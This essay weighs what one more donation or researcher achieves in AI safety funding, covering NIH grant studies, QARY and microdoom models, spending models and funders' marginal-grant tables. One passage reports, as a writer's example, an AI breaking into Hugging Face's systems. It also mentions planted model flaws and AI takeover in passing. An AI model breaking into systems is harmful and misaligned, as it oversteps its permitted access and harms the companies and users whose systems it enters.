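NIH staff have also studied scientists who hold several grants. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, found that laboratories published more as their annual funding rose to about $750,000, and less as it rose further. Cook and colleagues pointed out that Berg had not tested whether this peak was statistically significant.

*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* (Wahls, 2018) summarises later analyses. A scientist's first R01 grant, worth $200,000 a year before overhead, was associated with about five papers, and a third R01 of the same size with only about one more. When NIH staff measured output by citations, the return on an extra dollar was highest at about $400,000 a year per scientist, including overhead. It was only 25% to 40% as high at either $200,000 or $800,000. The return at $200,000 was presumably low because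 the smallest laboratories had too few people to work well. An extra dollar may therefore produce more than the previous one in a group funded below the level where returns peak.

Wahls wanted the NIH to give every scientist it funded between $200,000 and $800,000. He calculated that this would free enough money to fund more than 10,000 additional scientists at $400,000 each. He reasoned that about 80% of the money in a third grant was wasted, compared with what an unfunded scientist could do with it. But the five papers from a first grant are those the scientist published while holding it, and some might have been published without it. Jacob and Lefgren estimate that a grant adds one paper for a borderline applicant, so the gain from moving the money could be much smaller than Wahls supposed.

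Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* also objects that the studies show only correlation and that they count papers and citations, which are poor measures of progress against disease. It suggests that the NIH assign some applications at random to a track that favours people with few grants and see whether the results differ. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* adds that when a scientist holds several grants, nobody can say with confidence which one produced a given paper. For example, a third grant might pay for equipment that makes the first two appear more productive.

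The NIH has twice tried to act on this evidence. In 2017 it announced a limit equivalent to three R01s per scientist, then dropped it within about a month after protests from well-funded researchers. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *The NIH is proposing a grant cap that could help some labs* that the agency revived the idea in June 2026, proposing a limit of two, three or four grants. The NIH estimated that it could support 5,230 more scientists with a limit of two, and 1,900 more with a limit of four. Donna Ginther, an economist whose work the NIH cited, thought a cap made sense if the aim was to fund young scientists, but warned that it might reduce the amount of science done. She said that large laboratories can manage the loss of a grant, while a small one may have to close if a single grant is cancelled.

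### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

Funders often want scientists to work on something different, but getting them to switch is expensive. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied the NIH's requests for applications, which set money aside for particular topics. Scientists mostly pursued the requests that resembled their existing work, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

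An early draft of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* estimated how much extra funding it takes to get scientists to change the direction of their research. According to the abstract, reproduced in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name (2018), a shift of one standard deviation, which Myers called small, required a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply that a scientist who would do their usual work for about $330,000 a year would need about $1.33 million to do something slightly different. The published version (Myers, 2020) also concludes that switching costs are large, but adds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants seem to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

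Writing for LSE (2019), Myers described a comparison of scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of the NIH's budget. Those who won funding published more than those who didn't, and their work was closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

FHI's trouble getting academics to pursue its agenda looks fairly ordinary given these numbers. It would have been unusual for a two-year contract to permanently change what its postdocs worked on.

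### The 2025 cuts and later studies

By May 2025 the US government had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). It is too early to measure the effect on research. The first paper from an NIH grant has taken about 15 months on average, and Jacob and Lefgren followed their applicants for five years. Many terminations also reflected policy changes on particular subjects, such as diversity, so the scientists who lost grants differ from those who kept them.

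Even a perfect study of the cuts would leave the effect of a donation uncertain. A laboratory that loses a grant halfway through may abandon experiments it has mostly paid for and lose people it has trained. The same sum given to a laboratory that hasn't lost funding wouldn't necessarily produce as much as the cut destroyed.

Congress rejected the proposed 40% reduction in February 2026, but other changes at the NIH will make future studies harder. The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026) reports that the agency has stopped using fixed cut-offs, which Jacob and Lefgren's method relies on. In August the NIH proposed to stop reporting final scores. Applicants and NIH staff would see only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed" (Mondaq, *End Of The Score?*, 2026). Economists could still compare near misses with narrow wins if the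 NIH kept the underlying scores and released them for research, but a looser link between scores and funding would weaken the comparison.

### Which findings apply to AI safety groups

Jacob and Lefgren's estimate of one extra paper per grant is probably the figure that applies least well to AI safety, because rejected NIH applicants could turn to many other funders. AI safety has fewer funders, and Coefficient Giving provides most of the money. Suppose rejected NIH applicants replaced 80% of the money they lost, while a rejected safety group would replace only 40%. A grant would then add 20% of its value to an NIH applicant's budget and 60% to a safety group's. This difference will shrink as new funders enter AI safety.

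Cook and colleagues' results are a better fit because the groups they studied averaged 7.3 people, close to the average of about nine in the 2025 count of technical safety research organisations. The invented group, with ten researchers and a director, writes 20 papers a year, or 1.8 per person. If the next researcher adds 63% of that, the group gains about 1.15 papers for its $120,000, at roughly $105,000 each. That is close to the group's average cost of $100,000 per paper, because the saving on fixed costs and the loss from having only one director nearly cancel out. This estimate assumes that the director matters as much to the group's output as a British biology professor does, and it doesn't apply to a laboratory that plans to triple in size.

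The dollar amounts from the NIH do not apply to AI safety groups, because computing can cost these groups more than salaries. The $400,000 a year at which returns peaked for biomedical scientists would cover less than a year and a half of one postdoc with a computing allowance of $16,000 a month. Paper counts from before AI writing tools do not apply either. Ratios, such as that of an additional group member's output to the average member's, are more likely to hold.

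Myers's findings probably apply most strongly to established academics. A professor of machine learning or mathematics who has spent fifteen years on one subject resembles the scientists Myers studied, and a grant for safety research may fund a few years of related work before the professor returns to that subject. New graduates have less to give up, so they should be cheaper to bring into the field. But the Russian result is a reason for caution, because money for young scientists made no visible difference to what they published.

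AI safety funders can't easily replace this borrowed evidence with their own. Suppose a fund drew lots among borderline applicants and counted their papers five years later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it would need about

**16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²**

applicants in each group. Among the British biologists the standard deviation was 18.8 papers. Detecting an effect of one paper would take about 5,700 winners and as many losers, in a field whose technical organisations had 604 full-time staff in 2025. Adjusting for what each applicant had published before would reduce the number, though probably not by enough. An effect of five papers would need only about 230 in each group, which a large fund could reach over several years if it was willing to leave some of its decisions to chance.

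## From additional research to lower risk

Most donors to AI safety want an extra paper because it might make serious harm from AI less likely. To get from papers to risk, the formula for extra papers needs two more factors:

**reduction in risk = extra papers × q × k**

k is how much one more paper would lower the risk if nobody else would ever have done the work, and q is the share of that reduction that would not have happened without the paper. k can also be defined per researcher-year. Nobody has measured k or q for AI safety. People often estimate k by dividing what a whole body of research might achieve by the number of papers or researchers involved, which gives the effect of an average paper or researcher rather than an additional one.

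### Lives saved per dollar in 2011

The LessWrong post under which readers argued about FHI's hiring in 2011, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, contains an early attempt. In its model, one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, has the key insight behind advanced AI, and humanity survives if and only if that person takes safety seriously. A hundred good papers in the right journals would persuade some researchers who don't yet do so. The calculation is

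**reduction in risk per dollar = A × R ÷ (100 × C)**

A is the risk from AI, which the post puts at 10%. R is the share of researchers whom the papers would persuade, 30%. C is the cost of a paper, $100,000, or about one year of a doctoral student. The result is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar. The post converts this to a little over two lives saved per dollar, but multiplying it by the 7 billion people alive gives 21.

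This figure is an average, despite the post's title. A hundred papers would cost $10 million and lower the risk by three percentage points, and the formula credits each paper with a hundredth of that reduction. If the first ten papers persuaded 20% of researchers and the other ninety only 10% more, each of the first ten would lower the risk by 0.2 points and each of the rest by about 0.01. A commenter raised this concern by asking what an eleventh paper could add about the dangers of AI that the first ten had not covered. Another replied that technical papers on narrower questions, such as whether an AI's goals stay stable, would also spread the idea that safety matters.

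According to the post, this would be an extraordinarily good deal unless the effect was at least a thousand times smaller still, and its author could not find a reason to think so. Commenters soon suggested reasons for large reductions. GuySrinivasan estimated that the effect was ten times smaller because a careful researcher with the key insight might not finish a safe design before somebody else built an unsafe one, and another 30 times smaller because most researchers who came to believe in safety would not manage to act on it well. Together these reduce 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or about $14 per life. Another reader saw no reason to prefer a risk estimate of 10% to one of 0.000001%. That change alone raises the cost of saving a life from about five cents to $476,000.

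Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) raised a more basic objection: if the person who would have built a dangerous AI is persuaded not to, someone else will build it, so persuasion only delays the danger unless somebody also solves the technical problem. A participant in the workshop that produced the model added that careless projects may move faster than careful ones, in which case a random draw would overstate the chance of survival. One reader concluded that a simple model by very smart people can still be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

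### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models that measure research but not its effect on risk. The modellers thought estimating that effect would require strong assumptions, whereas they could find some evidence on how many people a programme reaches and what those people go on to study.

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, in the present. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less. A professor's year counts as ten of a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year counts as a tenth of a scientist's. For each participant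 in a programme, the model multiplies these weights by the chance that the participant still works in AI and by a discount for later research, then sums the result over 60 years. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with a simplified case. A $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and moves their future work from irrelevant subjects to adversarial robustness. Any who become scientists start in two years and work for 58 years, so each student produces an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten students together produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

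The full models give these results for real and hypothetical programmes:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
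| Prize for detecting hidden flaws planted in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The last column is also an average, because it divides a programme's whole benefit by its whole cost. A donor with $1 million could not buy 29,000 QARYs of social events, because that would take about 190 events and a conference has a limited number of researchers to invite. But about half the cost of the event was fixed, so a slightly larger one might have produced more benefit per dollar than this average. The modellers fitted curves to estimate how benefits would change with larger budgets, but they did so informally, using survey answers and their own intuition.

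Readers were puzzled that one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years. The modellers explained that they had assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average, working on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and had made small deductions for time and productivity. Without the assumption of tenfold ability, the scientist would produce only 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group, which looks slightly worse than the scientist in the table, would look eight times better. A commenter who searched the published code for the tenfold figure found every ability value set to one.

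Another commenter asked how a social event could add about half a QARY per attendee. The modellers had asked people with experience of such events what participants worked on before and after, rather than surveying the participants themselves, and had then applied the Center's own judgement of each subject's relevance. They agreed that this was far from perfect and wrote that the choice between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

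The discount for later research also matters a great deal. The modellers valued research 20% less for each year of delay, mainly because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, a year of research now is worth six years of research eight years later. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because researchers had more advanced models to study, a year of research now would be worth less than three months of research eight years later. A rough estimate for AI Safety Camp began at 333 QARYs per million dollars and fell to 75 after the discount and an allowance for participants who don't become scientists. It would halve again if those who do become scientists took three years to enter the field.

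### Microdooms and the average researcher

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated how much a safety researcher's career reduces risk, in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. The post used simple models in which the risk from AI was above 20% and about 350 people were working on safety.

One model assumed that these people were already lowering the risk by ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, which is an average of 286 each. It also assumed that a tenth of them accounted for 90% of the effect, so the median researcher averted only 31 microdooms.

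Another model allowed for diminishing returns. It supposed that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 points and that the effect grows with the logarithm of the workforce:

**total reduction = 20 points × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)**

With n at 350, the total is 10.2 points, nearly the same as before. The average is 291 microdooms per person, but the 351st person adds only about 49. An evaluator who used the average to estimate the next researcher's value would overstate it almost six times, even if the total were exactly right. The marginal figure also falls as the field grows. With 1,100 people, roughly the 2025 count, the next one adds about 16.

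| For a field of 350 people | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|
| Average, if the field lowers the risk by 10 points | 286 |
| Median researcher, if a tenth of people have 90% of the effect | 31 |
| Next researcher, with logarithmic returns | 49 |
| Next researcher, if growing to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 points in a straight line | 10 |

The gap between average and marginal value can depend on how likely a rare breakthrough is. Suppose that safety research lowers the risk only if somebody makes one particular discovery, which would lower it by 20 percentage points, and that each of the 350 researchers has the same small, independent chance of making it. If the field as a whole has a 5% chance, the average is 28.6 microdooms per person and the next researcher adds 27.8. If the field has a 50% chance, the average is 286 and the next researcher adds only 198, because half the time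 somebody else would have made the discovery. The average is therefore close to the marginal value when the field is unlikely to succeed, although the next researcher will then almost certainly not make the discovery. One of the 2011 commenters made the related point that an excellent paper could be worth a thousand good ones, and might make it unnecessary to write them.

The post concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. Saving as many through GiveWell's charities would cost $40 million, at $5,000 per life. But the minimum of one microdoom follows from the post's own assumptions, since every model starts with research that lowers the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. A commenter also pointed out that two people who agree on how much the risk will fall this decade can still disagree a hundredfold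 about microdooms, if one expects the danger to last a hundred times longer.

Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take such estimates literally and should combine them with what they expected beforehand. Suppose a donor initially expects one microdoom from a researcher, give or take a factor of ten, and thinks the logarithmic model's 49 could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, weighted by their precision, gives about two microdooms, which is double the donor's initial estimate but far below the model's 49.

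### A calculator for one more career

In 2026 a first-year student choosing a career at the University of Pennsylvania built a calculator for the value of one more safety researcher. It starts from a field of about 1,100 people and assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far lowers the remaining risk by 5%. Under the default settings, the student would graduate in 2029, work for 3.6 years before AI makes human research obsolete, and be less productive than average at first. The student would then contribute 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field.

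Other assumptions cover the risk of catastrophe (0.75%), the share of the work that nobody else would have done (30%) and the number of present and future people at stake (90 billion). The student, who tried to choose conservative inputs, estimated that the career would do at least as much good as giving GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year.

Comparing a career with the field's total can lead to the same mistake as before. Suppose that the field had done 1,000 researcher-years of work at the start of the period and will have done 15,000 by the end. This is 3.9 doublings, so at 5% per doubling the risk falls by about 18%. Dividing this reduction equally among the added researcher-years would credit each with about three times the reduction that the last one produces. A person who joins a growing field should use the smaller figure, because most of the research would have happened without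 them.

The calculator's inputs caused a larger error. The student had attributed the 0.75% risk estimate to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but one of its members wrote that the group's published estimate was 25%. The result scales with the risk, so this correction alone would raise $5.1 million a year to about $170 million. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, could not say where 0.75% had come from and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The forecaster thought the other inputs looked reasonable. Lowering the assumed effect of a doubling from 5% to 3%, however, reduced the answer to about $1 million a year, and the student had found no measurement of that effect.

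All these figures assume that safety research helps. One commenter believed that much past work had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student suggested assuming a 10% chance that research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the expected benefit by a fifth. Another commenter pointed to a different model, in which a small alignment project has a 96.4% chance of no effect, and any effect it does have has a 30% chance of being bad. The project therefore has a 2.5% chance of doing good and a 1.1% chance of doing harm, so whether it is expected to help or harm overall depends heavily on how large each effect would be.

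### Research that would have happened anyway

The calculator's 30% applies to career choices. If the student turns down a job in safety research, the employer will usually hire somebody else, so the student's contribution from taking the job is the difference between what the two would achieve. A donor who pays for an additional post creates a job that would not otherwise exist. The student noted that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people doing the research was growing only 1.25-fold. If many of those applicants are good, an employer can easily find someone else for an existing job, and a donor who funds a new one can expect it to be filled.

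The value of a donation also depends on whether somebody else would have produced the same result later. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models will be useful for five years, until newer systems make it obsolete. If another group would have published it six months later, the donation buys six months of its use, and q is 0.1. But if companies must decide within those six months how to train a dangerous system, those months could account for almost all of the method's value.

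This kind of replacement is separate from displacement. A donation can be entirely additional to a group's budget and still pay for a paper that a company would have published anyway. This would not appear in any accounts, but a donor could look at how often, and in which subjects, several groups announce similar results within months of each other.

### What AI companies would pay for themselves

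In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that q is close to zero for much of the work donors support. AI companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, since an AI that causes harm damages the company's brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. A profit-maximising company will spend on safety until another dollar spent there earns no more than another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If outsiders do some of the same safety work for free, the company can do less itself. Companies would, for example, fund work on training models not to take harmful actions even without donors.

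In effect, the company becomes another funder that responds to the donation, so the earlier formula for displacement applies. Suppose that for every $100,000 of outside research, a company cuts its own safety spending by $80,000 and moves the money to capability research. If the donor thinks a dollar of capability research does a tenth as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good, the donation is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12, or 12% of the amount given.

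Much depends on what the company does with the resources it saves. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Gan asks which of the other two uses should give up computing for safety, but the model can also be used to study moving computing away from safety. Moving one percentage point from safety to customers would not bring new capabilities any sooner, while moving it to capability research would speed that research up by about 1%, because in Gan's scenario its pace depends on the square root of the computing it uses.

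The writer conceded that people who care about catastrophes may do better work than a company would demand for commercial reasons, and that some companies may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. Until recently, companies had little commercial interest in preventing the worst outcomes, so donors had probably not wasted much on work of this kind. The writer also accepted that the argument hardly applies to ambitious research with no near-term commercial use, or to methods for checking that countries comply with an AI treaty.

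There are further reasons to doubt that outside work simply replaces a company's own. A cheaper or better safety method raises the return on further safety spending, so the company might spend more. Outsiders usually publish their methods, whereas a company may keep a method from its rivals. A company also cannot produce an independent test of its own AI, however much it spends. Outside work is most likely to replace a company's own when it closely resembles something the company was about to do. A donor can partly check this by asking researchers at the companies.

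The same writer also argued that visible warning signs lead companies and governments to do more about safety, which leads to fewer warning signs and less concern. Donors who prevent small failures may therefore only delay the response. The writer's main example was a recent incident in which an AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer thought companies had a much stronger interest in security afterwards. On this view, research that makes today's models look safe might be useless or slightly harmful until AI is capable of taking over, when large failures would no longer serve as warnings.

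This is a risky basis for giving, because it requires an accident to be bad enough to change policy but not irreversible, and governments to then respond well. The writer also admitted being very uncertain about when AI could take over. The writer recommended political advocacy, but the argument against safety research applies there too, because technology companies can respond by raising their lobbying budgets. The writer replied that this would at least cost the companies money, and that people distrust them.

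Even where the company argument is right, it supports a higher q but not a higher k. Research that no company would fund has a high q, but companies may have ignored it because it is unlikely to work, in which case k is low.

### The case for spending far more in total

Economists have approached the question from the other end, by asking how much a whole society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies

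**safety spending ÷ other spending = elasticity × risk × value of life**

The elasticity is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending. With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of average consumption, the answer is 1.8%. Jones's fuller baseline gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, the average was 8.1%, although a third of them gave zero. Jones declined to name an exact amount in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), but said it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of US GDP would be about $290 billion a year, nearly 300 times the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit in 2026.

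The model assumes the effectiveness of that spending and does not measure it. In the baseline, half the risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that. A commenter in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum discussion of the paper, asked what Jones had assumed about the reduction in risk per dollar, and feared that a sudden $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.)

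The baseline result is also hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. At the current GDP per head of $85,000, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. According to Jones, this would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Giving weight to future generations could still justify very large sums, but the case based only on people alive today looks much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

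*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that even if the risk of catastrophe is around 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But this figure comes from comparing a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome. It therefore measures the value of complete safety and doesn't show how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

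These models imply very different reductions in risk per dollar. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, the first $1 million lowers the risk by about 0.0001 microdooms. The 2011 post's figure implies a reduction of 3,000 microdooms for the same sum, about 25 million times as much. Both calculations led to the conclusion that people should spend more on safety, so that conclusion depends little on knowing how much a dollar reduces the risk.

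A high optimal total also doesn't show what any one organisation would do with more money. Jones's elasticity describes all safety spending together, including laboratories, computing and staff that don't yet exist. A donor can't use it to judge whether an eleventh researcher would get enough supervision in a group of ten, or what a gift to FHI would have achieved during its hiring freeze.

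## Estimating what the next donation will do

To find out what an eleventh researcher would add, a donor has to ask the group or rely on people who have compared it with others. AI safety funders get this information in four main ways: organisations state what they would do with more money, grantmakers describe the grants they would make at different budgets, evaluators draw a curve for each organisation, and forecasters estimate results with and without a gift.

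### Organisations' own plans

Each year, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, holds a week for organisations to describe what they would do with extra money. The EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week (2025)* (2025) lists the posts from 17 to 23 November of that year, on topics ranging from vaccines to farmed shrimp. In the thread for short answers, Howard and Tremlett asked each organisation how it was likely to use more donations. For example, they wanted to know how much more productive an organisation would become if it hired an assistant with the money.

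Some organisations specified what a donation would buy. According to the forum's summary table, *Meet the Candidates* (2025), 1Day Sooner, a health charity, would use $50,000 to hire a contractor to pursue federal funding for hepatitis C work, and $200,000 to hire a full-time employee. MATS gave the cost of an additional fellow, but most of its other figures were totals, such as 446 alumni and more than 120 papers in three and a half years, or about 0.27 papers per alumnus. Dividing the cost of an additional fellow by 0.27 gives roughly $150,000 per paper. This figure combines a marginal cost with an average output, so it is neither the marginal nor the average cost of a paper.

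Nobody checks these answers, and an organisation naturally describes the most attractive possible use of the money, even if it would do that anyway. Organisations also had to post to enter a vote on how to divide a pool of donations, so even one with no urgent funding gap had a reason to take part. The *Giving Season 2025 announcement* (2025) estimates that organisations raised $130,000 to $150,000 by posting during the previous year's season, which is too little to give a large organisation much reason to prepare a careful answer.

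In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues against thinking only about the margin, because donors who do so reward organisations for putting their best work at risk. To such donors, a group that pays for its most valuable project first and then seeks donations for its least valuable one looks worse than a group that does the reverse.

A donor can weaken this incentive by asking the group to rank everything in its budget by priority, which shows what it would cut first without the gift. If a group would really cut its best project first, that suggests poor management. Mowshowitz also wants donors to reward good past work, because researchers who must justify themselves every year do worse research. A marginal estimate for a single year leaves out the benefit of freeing researchers from that pressure.

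### Grants at different budgets

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund publicly described what it would fund with each additional million dollars. In the year to March 2023 it had made 263 grants, averaging about $34,600, from 878 applications. A fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the fund approved applications whose average score passed a threshold.

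Caleb Parikh of the fund ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs from the top, which showed how far down the list a given budget would reach. Parikh and a colleague, Linch Zhang, then drew grants at random from each band of the list, and Zhang blended them into fictional but representative examples.

| Raised over six months | Examples of what the fund would add at this level |
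|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended theoretical computer scientist ($55,000) |
| $1 million | A year's stipend for a machine-learning researcher with a new way of studying how models work inside ($120,000) |
| $5 million | Nine months' support for a recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | A year's support for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced little, to try another subject ($85,000) |
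| $10 million | Conference travel for a student whose paper the managers think unimportant ($2,000) |

The fund already had about $1 million in reserves and promises, so it could pay the theoretical computer scientist without new donors. A new donation would have gone to projects like the master's graduate's. Parikh and Zhang wrote the post partly because donors often assume they are paying for a charity's average work, or even its best.

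The managers scored applications mainly to decide whether they passed the threshold, so their scores were precise only near it. The first and last rows of the table are therefore the least reliable, but a donor giving an ordinary sum mostly needs the rows near the threshold. The fund might also have behaved differently with a very small or very large budget. With only $100,000, many of its grantmakers would probably have quit, and with $10 million it might have looked for better projects instead of funding weaker applications.

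Drawing grants at random also gives small ones too much weight. The $5 million band included a $2,500 grant for two weeks of legal research alongside the $75,000 one. A donor's dollar is 30 times as likely to go to the larger grant, so a commenter, Vasco Grilo, suggested weighting the draw by size.

In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly rejected. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which the fund published later, described cases on both sides of the funding cutoff. These lists are more useful to most donors than the original list, because a $10,000 gift moves the cutoff only slightly. But outsiders can't check how a fictional project turned out.

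### A curve for every organisation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. In the simplest case, an evaluator's answer is a straight line:

**value of the next dollar = a × (1 − x ÷ M)**

Here a is the value of the first dollar, x is the amount the organisation has received so far, and M is the amount at which an additional dollar is worth nothing. Evaluators can also replace the line with a curve. Software then allocates each evaluator's budget in small steps, always to the organisation where the next dollar is worth most.

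Suppose an evaluator has $400,000 for two laboratories. The first dollar is worth 10 units at laboratory A, which can use $200,000, and 8 units at laboratory B, which can use $800,000. The software gives A $100,000 and B $300,000, at which point another dollar is worth 5 units at either. The dollars given so far are worth an average of 7.5 units each at A and 6.5 at B. If the evaluator receives another $120,000, A gets $20,000 and B gets $100,000, because the value of an additional dollar falls more slowly at B.

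The same arithmetic makes the allocation depend heavily on M. If the evaluator thought B could use only $400,000, B would get about $257,000 of the original budget instead of $300,000, although its first dollar would be worth just as much. An organisation therefore gets more money if it convinces evaluators that it could use more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors decide how much money each evaluator directs, so an organisation can receive a lot of money even if only a few evaluators support it. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, $1,561,000 of it from a panel of three evaluators and $46,000 from the main panel of six. The fund also simulated one more evaluator by averaging all the evaluators' curves, and the simulation allocated nothing to MIRI and $676,000 to FAR.AI.

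Because the curves extend beyond the available budget, the fund can calculate what it would have funded with more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) does this for an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. Timaeus, in the first row below, is a research nonprofit founded by MATS alumni.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | From an extra $5 million | From an extra $15 million |
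|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $90,000 | $220,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | $60,000 | $210,000 |
| A laboratory at Cornell University | $170,000 | $60,000 | $130,000 |

METR would receive 4.4% of the first $5 million and 9.9% of the next $10 million. Part of the increase may come from a change of method. Jaan Tallinn had specified how much to trust each evaluator with the first $5 million, but the fund had to extrapolate his preferences for the rest.

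The lists also go out of date quickly. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), MATS would have received $220,000 of an extra $5 million, and METR nothing. A few months later, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $23 million for MATS. A donor who relied on the 2024 list the following summer would have greatly overestimated MATS's need.

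The effect of an outside donation also depends on how the fund is paying. Of the $276,000 for Timaeus, $206,000 was a pledge to match other people's donations. If the fund matched them dollar for dollar, a gift of $100,000 would bring Timaeus $200,000, as long as at least $100,000 of the pledge remained.

One of the 2026 evaluators criticised the whole process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. An experienced colleague had drawn curves on which no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after the critic objected. (Another evaluator, who may have been this colleague, replied that the limit made more sense in context.) The critic also thought evaluators gave too little attention to applicants' runway and to whether Good Ventures would have funded them anyway. If so, the curves would overstate what a grant changes, even if the evaluators judged the research well.

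Evaluators also had little time. The fund asked them to spend 30 hours, skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on 50, which left at most 36 minutes on average for each of the 50. The fund replied that evaluators divide up the closer investigations. The critic still guessed that the resulting grants had more than half the value that a better system could achieve with the same money. Mowshowitz, who took part in the same round, accepted the specific criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* but remained positive overall. Mowshowitz added that a single curve has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and saw no way to avoid this without making the process even more complicated.

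### Forecasts with and without a gift

In 2026, FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, forecast one result for each of 18 AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July, at three gift sizes. Each result requires someone outside the organisation to take a costly, documented action based on its new work by the end of 2028. For a research group, this might mean that two unconnected safety organisations use its methods.

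The gift sizes refer to one donor's decision, so other people may still fund the project in the $0 column. The difference between the columns therefore already allows for displacement. FutureSearch also tried to avoid treating a gift as evidence of a project's quality. Careful donors tend to choose good projects, so the projects they fund would tend to do better even if the money made no difference.

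| Organisation | Result forecast | Full request | Chance at $0 | Chance with part | Chance with all | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 legislators in G7 countries outside the US support its campaign statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 54% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups or researchers build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 47% | 59% | 2.7 |
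| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its research | $400,000 | 38% | 45% | 55% | 4.3 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 20% | 26% | 20 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 47% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents act on its research | $2,900,000 | 12% | 15% | 21% | 0.3 |

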